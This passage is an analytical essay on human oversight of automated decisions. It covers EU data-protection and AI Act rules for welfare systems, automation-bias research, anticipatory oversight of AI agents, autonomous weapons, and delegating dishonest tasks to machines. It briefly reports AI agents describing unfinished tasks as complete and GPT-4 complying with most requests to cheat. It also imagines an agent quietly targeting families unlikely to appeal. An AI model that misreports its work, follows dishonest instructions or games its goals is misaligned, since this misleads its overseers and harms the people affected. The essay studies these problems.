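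A claimant could use this judgment against the welfare office if its caseworkers approve nearly every recommendation to stop a payment. She could argue that the recommendation is itself the decision. Guidelines adopted by EU data protection regulators in 2018 would support her, because they say that human involvement must be more than a token gesture and must come from someone with the authority and competence to change the outcome. It is less clear whether a court would agree, because the SCHUFA judgment closed a gap between two companies, whereas the welfare office both runs the system and makes the decision. A national law could also authorise automated benefit decisions, as long as it included the required safeguards.

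Article 22 may change. The European Commission has proposed loosening it in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austrian workers in Brussels, says this would abandon the general ban. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, found in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that an early draft from the member states appeared to drop the change. The Council of the EU announced on 21 October that the states had agreed their position (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). They still have to negotiate with the European Parliament, White reported the next day in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. Article 22 applies as it stands until those talks produce a law.

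### What the claimant can find out

The right to contest a decision is of little use to someone who does not know the reasons for it. In the CJEU case *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment found that she was not creditworthy. When she asked the firm behind the assessment to explain it, the information she received suggested that her credit was very good.

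The judges held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles the company had actually applied to her data. It must be short and clear enough for her to use in contesting the decision. A mathematical formula would not be enough, nor would a detailed account of every step. The company must provide this explanation even if its system is complicated. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data about her would have changed the result. If the company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must show the material to a regulator or court, which then decides how much she may see. National law cannot create a blanket exemption for trade secrets.

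This kind of explanation would probably have exposed the mistake in the welfare case. The office would have had to tell the mother that her payments would have continued if it had not counted certain payslips as hers, and she would have known at once that the payslips weren't hers. But the explanation would have to come quickly. In October 2019, an Austrian court ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain itself, and the customer was still trying to enforce the order when the CJEU ruled more than five years later.

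The judgment also leaves a loophole. The right to an explanation it describes belongs only to people affected by automated decisions as Article 22 defines them. If a court accepted that the caseworker had really made the decision, the mother could still ask for the data the office held about her, but she might lose her right to have the system's reasoning explained. So a reviewer who does nothing to prevent mistakes could make them harder for the claimant to discover.

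### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, comes closer to closing this loophole. The European Commission explains in its official summary, *AI Act*, that the law was introduced partly because people often cannot find out why an AI system reached its result, so it is hard to tell whether someone applying for a public benefit was treated unfairly. The Act has special rules for high-risk systems, including those that public authorities use to grant, reduce or withdraw essential benefits.

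Article 14 covers the design of such systems, and its duties fall mainly on the developer, which the Act calls the provider. People must be able to oversee the system effectively while it is in use. In proportion to the risk, the design must allow them to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- stay aware that they may rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
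- disregard, override or reverse that output
- stop the system safely.

A screen that shows a verdict and a confidence score without the evidence would probably fail to meet the third of these requirements, and perhaps the first.

Article 26 requires the deployer, here the office, to follow the developer's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It does not mention time, so an office could argue that a trained caseworker with a reject button satisfies it, however many files she has to clear. But a court might well count a reasonable workload as part of the necessary support.

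Article 86 gives anyone significantly harmed by a decision the right to a clear explanation from the deployer of the part a high-risk system played in it and of the decision's main elements. The right also covers decisions that are not solely automated, so the office could not avoid this duty by citing the caseworker's involvement.

None of this helps a claimant yet. The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but a part of the Digital Omnibus that is already law postponed them. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Article 86 depends on the same classification of high-risk systems, so claimants may struggle to rely on it before those dates.

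### How well reviewers catch errors

All these rules assume that a suitable person, given the chance, will notice when the machine is wrong. Psychologists have been testing this assumption since the 1990s, and they call excessive reliance on a machine "automation bias". In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students watch simulated flight instruments. Students without a computer aid responded to 97% of the events that needed a response. Students with an aid that usually alerted them responded to only 59% of the events it missed, although their instruments still showed those events.

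Experience offers some protection against being misled by AI. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to grade breast scans using suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were right, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience graded about 80% of scans correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced graded 20% correctly and the most experienced 46%.

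Training people to use AI may not be enough either. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on AI, which covered how to evaluate its output critically. The doctors diagnosed six written cases with advice from a language model. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored 73% on average, against 85% for the others. The trial was small, but few welfare offices are likely to give their caseworkers nearly as much training.

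Reviewers also tend to miss unfairness. For *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), Gaudeul and colleagues at the European Commission's research service recruited 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy to make hiring and lending decisions with advice from an AI system. The participants were as likely to follow a system that discriminated as one that did not, probably because unfairness is a pattern across many cases and each participant saw only a few. An office therefore cannot rely on the people who approve individual files to detect discrimination.

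Officials may accept advice selectively, too. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) report three experiments in the Netherlands about teachers' employment contracts. They did not find that people trusted an algorithm more than a human expert. In the second experiment, with 904 participants, people were more willing to follow advice from either source when it matched a stereotype about an ethnic minority. The third, with 1,345 civil servants, did not reproduce this result. It took place shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, which may have made officials more careful, at least for a time.

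Evidence from real offices is scarcer and harder to interpret. Poland used software to sort unemployed people into three groups that determined what help they could get. Job centre staff could change the result, but according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, they did so in fewer than one case in a hundred. It seems unlikely that they changed so few because the software was nearly always right, given how little information it had about each person.

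The best evidence in favour of reviewers comes from Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, where call workers use a risk score to help decide which reports of child neglect or abuse to investigate. A technical fault made the tool display some wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that the workers were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even though nobody had told them about the fault.

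One likely reason they did better than the radiologists and the students is that they had evidence of their own. They had spoken to the person making the report and could look up the family's records, so a strange score stood out. The welfare caseworker sees a verdict and has nothing to compare it with. If so, giving her the payslips would do more good than warning her about automation bias. Access to evidence cannot be the whole explanation, though, because the students had accurate instruments and the radiologists had the scans.

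Even a good reviewer can make a good system's decisions worse. In *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that people and AI working together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to improve results when the people were better than the AI, and to worsen them when the AI was better. As AI improves, the argument that reviewers reduce errors therefore gets weaker for many tasks, but the argument that a claimant needs someone to hear her objection does not depend on error rates.

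### Two hundred files a day

Workloads in a typical office make this worse. Suppose the office raises the caseworker's target from 60 files a day to 200. In an eight-hour day without breaks, she has 2.4 minutes for each file. Calling up the payslips takes five minutes, so she cannot check every file, however well trained or conscientious she is.

Suppose also that the system is wrong in 2% of cases, or four files a day. If she spots wrong recommendations as often as the most experienced radiologists did, which is optimistic at that speed, she will catch just under two of them. Over 220 working days, she will approve about 480 wrong decisions.

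She will also make mistakes. If she wrongly rejects 2% of the 196 correct recommendations, that adds almost four errors a day, so the office would make about six errors a day with her review and four without it. Mistakenly paying a family for another month usually does less harm than mistakenly cutting it off, but an office that has never counted either kind of error cannot know whether its reviewers help.

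Checking all 200 files for ten minutes each would take 2,000 minutes, a day's work for more than four people. That might cancel the savings the office bought the system to make. The office could instead fully check only the recommendations that would stop a payment, and test those checks by planting files with known errors. Airports test their screeners in a similar way, by adding images of weapons to X-rays of ordinary bags. If the caseworkers catch a third of the planted errors, the director would have to give the council committee that figure when telling it that a human being checks every decision.

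### The moral crumple zone

When review fails, the reviewer is the easiest person to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this problem in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the human operator of a complex automated system can similarly absorb the moral and legal blame when the system fails, despite having had little control over it. This protects the technology and the company behind it rather than the person. She developed the idea from the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979 and the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009.

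In March 2018, for example, a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the software had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never identified her as a pedestrian, because its designers had not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber had turned off the car's built-in emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving, and relied on the person behind the wheel to step in. A few months before the crash, it had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one.

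That person was Rafaela Vasquez, who had been looking down at her phone. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, and charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

Vasquez was partly to blame for the crash. Watching the road was her job, and the safety board named her failure to do it as the probable cause. The board also blamed Uber's poor safety culture, including the company's failure to deal with people's well-known tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that nearly always works. Only Vasquez faced criminal charges, but an operator can be at fault even when others who deserve at least as much blame escape it.

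The caseworker with 200 files has a weaker defence against blame than Uber but a stronger one than Vasquez. She was working as fast as her target demanded and could not have read everything, however attentive she was. If the office disciplined her for missing the mother's file, it would be using her as a crumple zone.

### Whether oversight rules make things worse

Ben Green, who studies government algorithms, thinks that rules requiring human review can do harm even when officials follow them. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 such policies. Some prohibited solely automated decisions, some required officials to keep their discretion, and some required "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that the evidence gives little reason to expect people to do what any of these policies require.

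His more serious charge is that the policies legitimise bad systems. A government that could not defend letting an algorithm decide who loses a benefit can buy the same algorithm, add a reviewer and call it decision support. Voters feel reassured, the agency and the developer can blame the reviewer, and the debate moves away from whether the government should use the algorithm. The Dutch childcare case fits this description quite well, because staff examined every file that the risk model selected and the process still ruined families.

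Green wants to reverse the burden of proof. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to show that the algorithm suits the decision and present evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then review the agency's case and could reject it. Under this rule, the welfare office would have to run its planted-error test before buying the system.

One reply is that review works if institutions give reviewers the evidence, time, training and authority to say no without harming their careers. The Allegheny study partly supports this, and Article 26 of the AI Act requires some of these measures. Green could accept all of them and still ask agencies to prove that they have put them in place. His argument is much stronger against review done as a formality than against review at a claimant's request. When the mother explains that she has never worked for the employer on the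 payslips, she gives the official information that the system did not have. Most of the failures in the experiments happened when reviewers had nobody to tell them that something was wrong.

### Oversight in advance

Reviewing every decision makes even less sense for an AI agent that takes hundreds of small steps on its own. Approving each step would defeat the purpose of using the agent, and checking only monthly totals would catch harm too late. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) therefore want people to do more of the oversight before the agent starts. They imagine a research leader whose agent handles her correspondence and declines some meetings. Each refusal has a sensible reason and would look fine to a reviewer, but over a week the agent turns away mostly students, because students ask at short notice.

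Their solution is a written agenda that covers four things, which the director of the welfare office might fill in like this:

| Part of the agenda | What the director could write |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Stop payments only to people who no longer qualify |
| Limits on authority | Never stop a payment because of a name match alone |
| Considerations | Give families the benefit of the doubt when their rent depends on the payment |
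| When to hand over to a person | The employer or address on a payslip differs from the claim form |

The agent works within the agenda, and software outside the agent enforces some of the limits. Afterwards the director inspects what the agent did across many cases and revises the agenda. She might find that people with common surnames lose their payments unusually often. Inspection will not protect the first families affected by an unforeseen problem, but it should reduce the number affected later. It requires independent records, because agents' reports of their own work can be wrong. Baum and colleagues cite a 2026 study of live agents by Shapira and others, which documented eleven kinds of failure, including agents reporting unfinished tasks as complete.

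Under the scheme, whoever sets the agenda must explain any harm that their role required them to guard against, even if they did nothing wrong. The philosopher David Shoemaker objects that people cannot answer for a harm they had no chance to foresee. Baum and colleagues reply that the person had an earlier chance to take precautions against that type of harm, which is enough for a duty to explain, though not for blame. If the software fails to keep to a reasonable agenda, the developer must answer as well. Each owes a full account, even when the other owes one too. This contradicts Tibebu and Shemtaga's axiom that shares of responsibility must add up to one, and it is much closer to how a council committee would treat the two.

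The argument from earlier precautions would not cover a director who started after the payments stopped, although she would still have to answer because of her post. The scheme also assumes that one person is in charge of the agent. Baum and colleagues say it does not yet extend to several people who share oversight or to an institution acting as the principal. This seriously limits its use in government, where a council, a director and a developer may each write part of the agenda.

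They concede that an organisation could turn all this into "oversight theatre", with a neat agenda, regular inspections and no change in what the agent does. Proper oversight would take time and attention, which the caseworker lacked. If nobody can oversee a high-risk agent effectively, Baum and colleagues would put off using it. If the director could not tell from the records what evidence had led the agent to stop each payment, she could still let it gather and sort the documents, but leave the decision to stop a payment to caseworkers with time to read them.

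## Decisions to kill

The principle that a human being must answer for AI matters most for weapons, because an army cannot undo a mistaken killing the way a welfare office can repay money it wrongly withheld from a family. The principle is also hardest to apply to weapons. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets by itself once a person has switched it on. Suppose a commander sends an autonomous drone to patrol a valley for two hours and destroy rocket launchers. It mistakes a lorry carrying irrigation pipes for a launcher and kills the driver and two passengers. The manufacturer had tested the drone on thousands of vehicles, but none carried pipes.

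### What two popes object to

Leo XIV discusses such weapons in paragraphs 197 to 200 of *Magnifica Humanitas*, where he rejects the idea of "artificial moral agents" and demands that the chain of responsibility for the use of force be identifiable and verifiable. If the drone cannot be a moral agent, that chain must consist of people, such as the commander who launched it, the officer who approved it for use in valleys and the engineers who chose the test vehicles.

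It is easier to identify who is responsible in an army than in most organisations, because armies have ranks and written orders. Verifying that responsibility is harder, because the army that fired keeps the records, often in secret, and the victims' families may live on the other side of a front line. An outsider could check the commander's account only if the drone had recorded its sensor data and someone independent could read the recording.

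In June 2024, Leo's predecessor Francis told the leaders of the G7 group of rich democracies, "No machine should ever choose to take the life of a human being." Perfect records would not meet this demand, because the drone would still have picked the lorry. Francis's demand is about who decides to kill, while Leo's demand for a chain of responsibility is about who answers for it afterwards, so an army could meet either one without meeting the other.

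### Killing for the right reasons

In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015), Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser defend a view close to Francis's without using theology. Sparrow had objected that nobody could fairly answer for what an autonomous weapon chose to do, but their objection would stand even if somebody could.

They ask readers to imagine a racist who longs to kill members of a certain ethnic group. His country is invaded by a state whose people mostly belong to that group, so he enlists and kills as many enemy soldiers as he can. He breaks none of the laws of war, and every person he kills is someone a decent soldier might also have killed. Something still seems wrong with what he does, and with an army that knowingly sends him when it could send someone else. They think the same of a sociopath who is not cruel but gives no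 weight to the fact that his shots kill people. Their argument then goes roughly like this:

1. A person who kills in war ought to do it for the right reasons, such as the need to defend others from attack.
2. To act for a reason, one must either have beliefs and desires or be able to see a fact as counting in favour of an act.
3. Machines can do neither.
4. So a machine that kills never does so for the right reasons, even when it picks exactly the targets that a good soldier would pick.
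5. So there is something morally wrong with letting machines make these decisions, however well they make them.

The first premise has a long history. Aquinas held that a just war requires proper authority, a just cause and a right intention in those who wage it. But he was writing about whole wars, and it is less obvious that each shot needs a good motive. Conscripts have often fired because they were frightened or because an officer was watching. Few people would say that a frightened conscript did wrong by killing an invader, though they might well say it of the racist. Perhaps soldiers only need to be free of vicious reasons, in which case the drone meets the requirement because it has none.

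The third premise is less secure than it was in 2015, because AI agents now seem to act for reasons, at least in a thin sense. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser would have to reply, much as Véliz does, that a being must care about a human life before it can take one for the right reasons.

Michael Robillard raises a different difficulty in *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* (2018). If the drone is not an agent, he argues, it only carries out decisions that its designers and commander made earlier, and those people can have good reasons. Nobody complains that a homing missile lacks the right motives. If the drone is enough of an agent to make its own decisions, it is much less clear that it cannot have reasons. The argument works only if a machine can decide but cannot have reasons, and it is not obvious that such a machine is possible.

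Robillard's reply works well for a missile fired at a particular ship, but less well for the drone in the valley, because the commander never formed a view about the lorry. She had a good reason to destroy rocket launchers but none to kill three people moving pipes. The longer a weapon patrols and the more kinds of target it can attack, the less the commander's reasons have to do with any particular death.

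### Arkin's case for machines that obey the law

The roboticist Ronald Arkin begins with how badly people behave in war. In *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009), he cites the US Army surgeon general's 2006 survey of troops in Iraq. Only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines agreed that they should treat civilians with dignity and respect. About one in ten admitted to mistreating civilians, such as by hitting them or damaging their property unnecessarily. 55% of soldiers and 40% of marines said they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent civilian.

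Arkin claims only that robots might eventually obey the laws of war better than human soldiers do, not that they could be perfectly ethical. A robot has no friends to avenge, and it does not need to shoot first when it cannot identify something, because an army can risk losing it. It would also be less likely to distort what it sees to fit what it expects. In 1988 the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. They believed the aircraft was diving towards them, although the ship's own computer correctly showed it climbing.

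His design includes an "ethical governor", software that sits between the robot's decision to fire and its weapon. The robot holds its fire by default, and the governor allows a shot only if the robot's orders require it and it would break no rule taken from the laws of war. It then searches for the weapon and firing position likely to do the least harm to civilians. Another component tracks a number that Arkin calls guilt, which rises whenever an attack does more damage than the robot had estimated. As it rises, the robot loses the use of one weapon after another.

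People who think responsibility requires feeling would not count that number as guilt. It might still do more than remorse usually does to prevent further shooting, because a soldier can feel remorse and keep firing.

The governor's decisions are only as reliable as the information it receives. It would not have saved the people in the lorry, because the drone had classified the lorry as a rocket launcher, which the law allows forces to attack. In 2003, an American Patriot air-defence battery in Kuwait similarly misclassified a returning British Tornado jet as an incoming missile. The crew had about a minute to decide, trusted the system and fired, killing both airmen. Arkin accepts that the technology must be shown to work, and he has supported a moratorium on such weapons until then, but not a ban.

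### Do better results settle who should decide?

Suppose Arkin is right that machines would wrongly kill fewer people than soldiers do. If soldiers at an army's checkpoints wrongly fire on 6 of every 10,000 cars, and machines on only 2, the motives of whoever guards the checkpoint hardly matter to the people in the four cars spared. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser can accept this, because they claim only that a machine's decision is morally deficient in at least one respect. Saving enough lives could outweigh that deficiency, much as a patient might accept a surgeon who operates only for the money.

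But the number of deaths depends on how often the machines are used as well as on their error rate. Machines cost less than soldiers, and no soldier dies when one is destroyed, so the army may use them more freely. If it sets up four times as many checkpoints, the machines will stop 40,000 cars and wrongly fire on 8 of them, which is more than the soldiers did. The machines' mistakes will also tend to happen together, because if the software mistakes pipes for rockets, every copy will do so until someone corrects it, whereas tired soldiers make different errors.

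Arkin's comparison also leaves out mercy, because he measures machines by whether they obey the law. The poet Robert Graves recalled that, while sniping in the First World War, he saw a German soldier taking a bath. The man was a lawful target, but Graves disliked the idea of shooting someone naked. Michael Walzer collects several such stories in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), and in most of them the soldier holds his fire. Nobody knows how many people have been spared this way. A machine that followed the law perfectly would shoot the enemy soldier in every one of these stories, and by Arkin's standard it would have made no mistakes.

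Graves, however, handed his rifle to the sergeant beside him, who killed the man. Although Graves's conscience kept him from firing, he still bore responsibility for the death.

Christof Heyns, then a United Nations investigator of unlawful killings, argued in 2013 that people have a right not to die by an algorithm's decision, because a machine cannot understand what it is taking from them. This objection would stand even if machines made fewer mistakes, because it applies equally to lawful killings. But it would also apply to artillery, since a shell fired from twenty kilometres away understands nothing and the gunner never sees who is under it. Heyns could reply that the gunner knows people will die and has accepted it. But a commander who launches an autonomous drone can know that too, so the objection is strongest when she does not know whom the drone might kill, or whether it will kill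 anyone.

If an army could show that its machines made fewer mistakes, it would have a good defence of its decision to use them. But, like the welfare office, it would still have to send someone to make that defence to the people it had harmed.

### Who answers under the laws of war

International law can hold states responsible and individuals criminally responsible. A state answers for what its armed forces do. A 1907 treaty required states that broke the laws of war to pay compensation, and the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions repeated the rule in 1977. A state could not escape this responsibility by arguing that a machine picked the target, because its own officers launched the machine.

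The difficulty is showing that the state broke a rule. The laws of war forbid attacks aimed at civilians and require attackers to take every feasible precaution, but an honest and reasonable mistake is not usually a violation. If the army tested the drone carefully and had good reason to think the valley was empty of civilians, it may have broken no rule. Even if the state did break one, victims can rarely sue a foreign state in their own courts, so they depend on their government to take up the claim.

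The main obstacle to holding individuals criminally responsible is proving intent. The Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, makes it a war crime to intentionally direct attacks at civilians, but the commander intended to hit rocket launchers. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia applied a slightly wider test and held that recklessness could be enough. Under that test, a commander might be guilty if she launched a drone that she knew could not tell a lorry from a launcher, but would not be if she had every reason to trust it.

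Prosecutors can also use command responsibility, the rule that commanders answer for crimes their subordinates commit. Article 28 of the Rome Statute requires roughly the following:

- forces under the commander's effective control committed a crime
- she knew about it or, in the circumstances, should have known
- she failed to take all necessary and reasonable steps to prevent it, stop it or report it for investigation.

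Human Rights Watch argued in a 2015 report that the doctrine of command responsibility fits autonomous weapons badly, although it seems suited to them because it covers leaders who did not do the killing themselves. A crime normally requires a guilty mind, and a drone has none, so the commander has no crime to prevent. The commander also could not have known about an error that no test had revealed. The duty to punish makes sense only if a court could try the subordinate.

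The knowledge requirement is much easier to meet after the first disaster. If the commander watches the recording of the lorry and sends the same drone out again with the same software, she knows what it may do. A prosecutor would probably not need command responsibility, because the second launch could itself be reckless. Criminal law therefore does little about the first unforeseen error and more about the second, provided that someone investigated the first and told her the result.

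Human crews benefit from the same gap. In October 2015 an American gunship attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, run by the charity Médecins Sans Frontières, and killed 42 people. The crew had mistaken it for a nearby building held by the Taliban. The US military disciplined 16 service members but charged none of them with a crime, on the grounds that nobody had intended to hit a hospital. The charity asked for an independent international inquiry and did not get one. This problem already exists without autonomous weapons, but they would make such cases harder to investigate because there would be no crew to interview.

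### What governments have agreed

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose members decide by consensus. In 2019 they endorsed eleven guiding principles. One requires people to keep responsibility for decisions to use weapons, because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". Under another, these weapons must operate within a responsible chain of human command. The United States, Russia and China all accepted this wording, which is not binding and does not specify how much a person has to decide.

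A group of government experts then did more detailed work. Its task was to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature" (UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, 2025). The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript.

The treaty's members met in Geneva that November to decide what to do next. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that 98 states supported negotiating a binding instrument or were open to it. Austria, Brazil, Mexico and four others led the push for one, arguing that the existing laws of war were not written with automated targeting in mind. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia maintained that existing law already covers these weapons. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) blames Russia for blocking formal negotiations,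 while JURIST names both Russia and the United States.

On 21 November the conference agreed on a compromise: the experts will draft an international instrument in 2027 and 2028, and governments will then decide whether to make it binding. This goes further than the old mandate because the experts will now write the instrument itself. But any one of the 128 members can still refuse to make it law. The Swiss government, whose ambassador chaired the meeting, called the result a significant step forward. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026), which promotes the laws of war, regretted that the conference had not agreed to negotiate binding rules. Three days later the ICRC's president told the UN Security Council that no weapon should put the conduct of hostilities "beyond the limits of human control".

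Russia's argument is partly right. Existing law does apply to the drone in the valley, and it would punish a commander who used it recklessly. But it doesn't specify how long a drone may patrol, how large an area it may cover or what it must record. New rules could specify all three, and a prosecutor could then show that a commander had broken them without proving what she knew about the software.

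The United States and China also discussed the subject directly when Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described what they had agreed. He said that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the administration's term for AI). He also said that both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

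The second version is a much weaker commitment than the first, which would cover every target a drone attacks. Hardly any army would launch a major operation without human involvement. Even under the first version, people would only be involved in decisions that the AI makes, rather than making those decisions themselves.

China's official account is even vaguer and does not mention weapons or military decisions. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should work together to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the understanding would work.

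Earlier statements by both governments also leave plenty of room for autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's 2023 directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which need not mean that a person approves each target. China told the Geneva talks in 2022 that some autonomous weapons are unacceptable, but its narrow definition covers only weapons that cannot be switched off once launched. A drone that its commander could recall at any point in a two-hour patrol would fall outside that definition, and she could argue that her involvement met the Pentagon's requirement for human judgment.

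## Conscience at work: delegation, dissent and refusal

Putting a person in charge of a drone or a welfare payment is a safeguard only if that person will sometimes refuse. Delegating to machines may weaken this safeguard, because people may ask a machine to do things they would not do themselves, and the machine may carry out orders that a human subordinate would have refused.

### A game with dice

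*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, Nature, 2025) tested both possibilities with a task that psychologists often use to measure honesty. Participants see ten die rolls in private and report the results, earning one US cent for each point they report. Honest reports earn about 35 cents on average, and reporting a six every time earns 60.

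In the first experiment, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or had a machine do it. The researchers varied how participants instructed the machine.

| Who reported, and how | What the participant did | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Reported each roll | 95% |
| Machine, by rules | Wrote down which number to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| Machine, by training data | Chose example reports that were honest, sometimes inflated or always six | About 50% |
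| Machine, by goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

A second experiment let 801 people choose whether to delegate. About half of them did, and their honesty fell in nearly the same way.

Köbis and colleagues explain this by people's discomfort at seeing themselves as cheats. A participant who has to write "if the die shows one, report six" can hardly miss that this is a lie, while someone who turns a dial towards profit has asked only for a good result. Similarly, Henry II of England is supposed to have asked in 1170 whether no one would rid him of Archbishop Thomas Becket, and four knights then killed Becket without being ordered to.

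The 15% figure needs careful interpretation. Only one of the dial's seven settings was fully honest, so people who chose a middle setting may not have known quite what they were asking for. But the results held when the researchers relabelled the ends of the dial. People may also find a vague instruction attractive because they don't know quite what they have asked for.

It is less clear that people behave worse because the agent is a machine. Köbis and colleagues had 390 participants write instructions in ordinary language for both a human agent and a language model. Participants described about a quarter of their instructions as requests to cheat, and the researchers found no evidence that they asked the machine for more cheating. Human agents can also make selfishness easier, as John Hamman, George Loewenstein and Roberto Weber had found earlier, in a 2010 study where people gave a stranger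 less money when they hired someone else to divide it.

Human agents complied with dishonest requests less often than the language model GPT-4 did. Köbis and colleagues recruited 975 people to act as agents and paid them a bonus for following instructions. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, human agents complied with 42% of requests to cheat as much as possible, while GPT-4 complied with 93%. In a second game, about declaring income for tax, the rates were 26% and 61%. Both humans and machines followed nearly all the honest instructions.

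The researchers also tried adding warnings. A general reminder that dishonesty violates fairness was less effective than an explicit ban on misreporting die rolls, placed at the end of the user's message. Such a ban works only if someone has foreseen that particular form of cheating. The models in the study are now old, so the exact rates probably do not describe current ones. But GPT-4, the oldest of the four, was also the easiest to correct, so there is no reason to assume that newer models will refuse more often unless their developers train them to.

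### From cents to offices

A participant in the game could gain about 25 cents by cheating, at the expense of a research budget, and had no boss, colleagues or auditor. Köbis and colleagues cite studies in which the die-roll task predicts fare-dodging and deceptive selling, so it seems to reflect dishonesty outside the experiment. The results cannot show that only 15% of managers would be honest. The comparison between methods is more likely to apply to real workplaces, because officials too would rather not think of themselves as cheats.

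Suppose the welfare manager tells an AI agent to cut overpayments by a tenth. The agent might learn that families who are unlikely to appeal are less likely to have their payments restored, and target those families. The manager never asked for this. If she had needed to write it down as a rule, she might have been too ashamed to do so, and if she had written it, the council committee could have read it afterwards. So an office has a reason to make managers spell out what an agent may do, even where a one-line goal would produce good results.

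However, the experiments may underestimate how often human agents comply, because employees with rent to pay have more to lose than strangers playing for a small bonus. At Wells Fargo, an American bank, managers set sales targets and employees opened as many as 3.5 million accounts that customers may not have authorised. The bank dismissed about 5,300 people for it.

Even so, a scheme that needs many people can fail if one of them refuses. If cutting off eligible families required three caseworkers, and each complied 42% of the time independently of the others, the chance that all three would comply is 0.42³, or about 7%. One AI agent could do the work of all three, and at GPT-4's rate it would comply 93% of the time. The true gap between 7% and 93% is surely smaller, because real caseworkers influence one another and a dishonest manager would pick the most compliant ones. But a caseworker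 who refuses can also tell someone outside the office about the scheme.

### Refusing, reporting and breaking the law

In *Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo XIV appeals to developers (paragraph 111) and researchers (paragraph 209). These appeals make sense only if such people have real choices, and he thinks the designers of a tool do. An engineer who takes the appeal seriously still has to decide what to do if her employer disagrees.

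The welfare caseworker might decline to do the work, for example by telling her manager that she will no longer approve files she has not read. This is conscientious refusal. Its main purpose is to keep her from doing what she believes is wrong. Her conviction must be sincere, but she need not convince anyone else or make her refusal public.

Whistleblowing means passing on information about wrongdoing or danger to someone who can act on it. The caseworker would be a whistleblower if she sent the developer's unopened warning to the ombudsman. She would be asking others to rely on her account, and her colleagues might lose their jobs because of it, so she would need evidence as well as conviction.

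John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971) defines civil disobedience as a public, non-violent and conscientious breach of the law that aims to change laws or government policies. Those who commit it accept the legal penalty, partly to show that they are sincere. Members of the protest group Stop AI came close to this definition when they blocked the doors of OpenAI's San Francisco office and let the police arrest them, but their target was a company rather than a government.

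Philosophers disagree about when an employee has a duty to blow the whistle. Richard De George argued that employees must go public only if they have documents that would convince an impartial observer and good reason to think that disclosure will prevent serious harm. Few warnings about future AI systems could meet that standard, because the harm has not happened yet. Michael Davis instead based the duty on complicity, arguing that people must reveal a serious wrong if their own work will otherwise contribute to it. This is close to the Catholic idea of cooperation in evil. Davis's account applies more clearly to an engineer whose code is in the dangerous system than to a colleague who only overheard something about it.

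### A letter, a resignation and three dismissals

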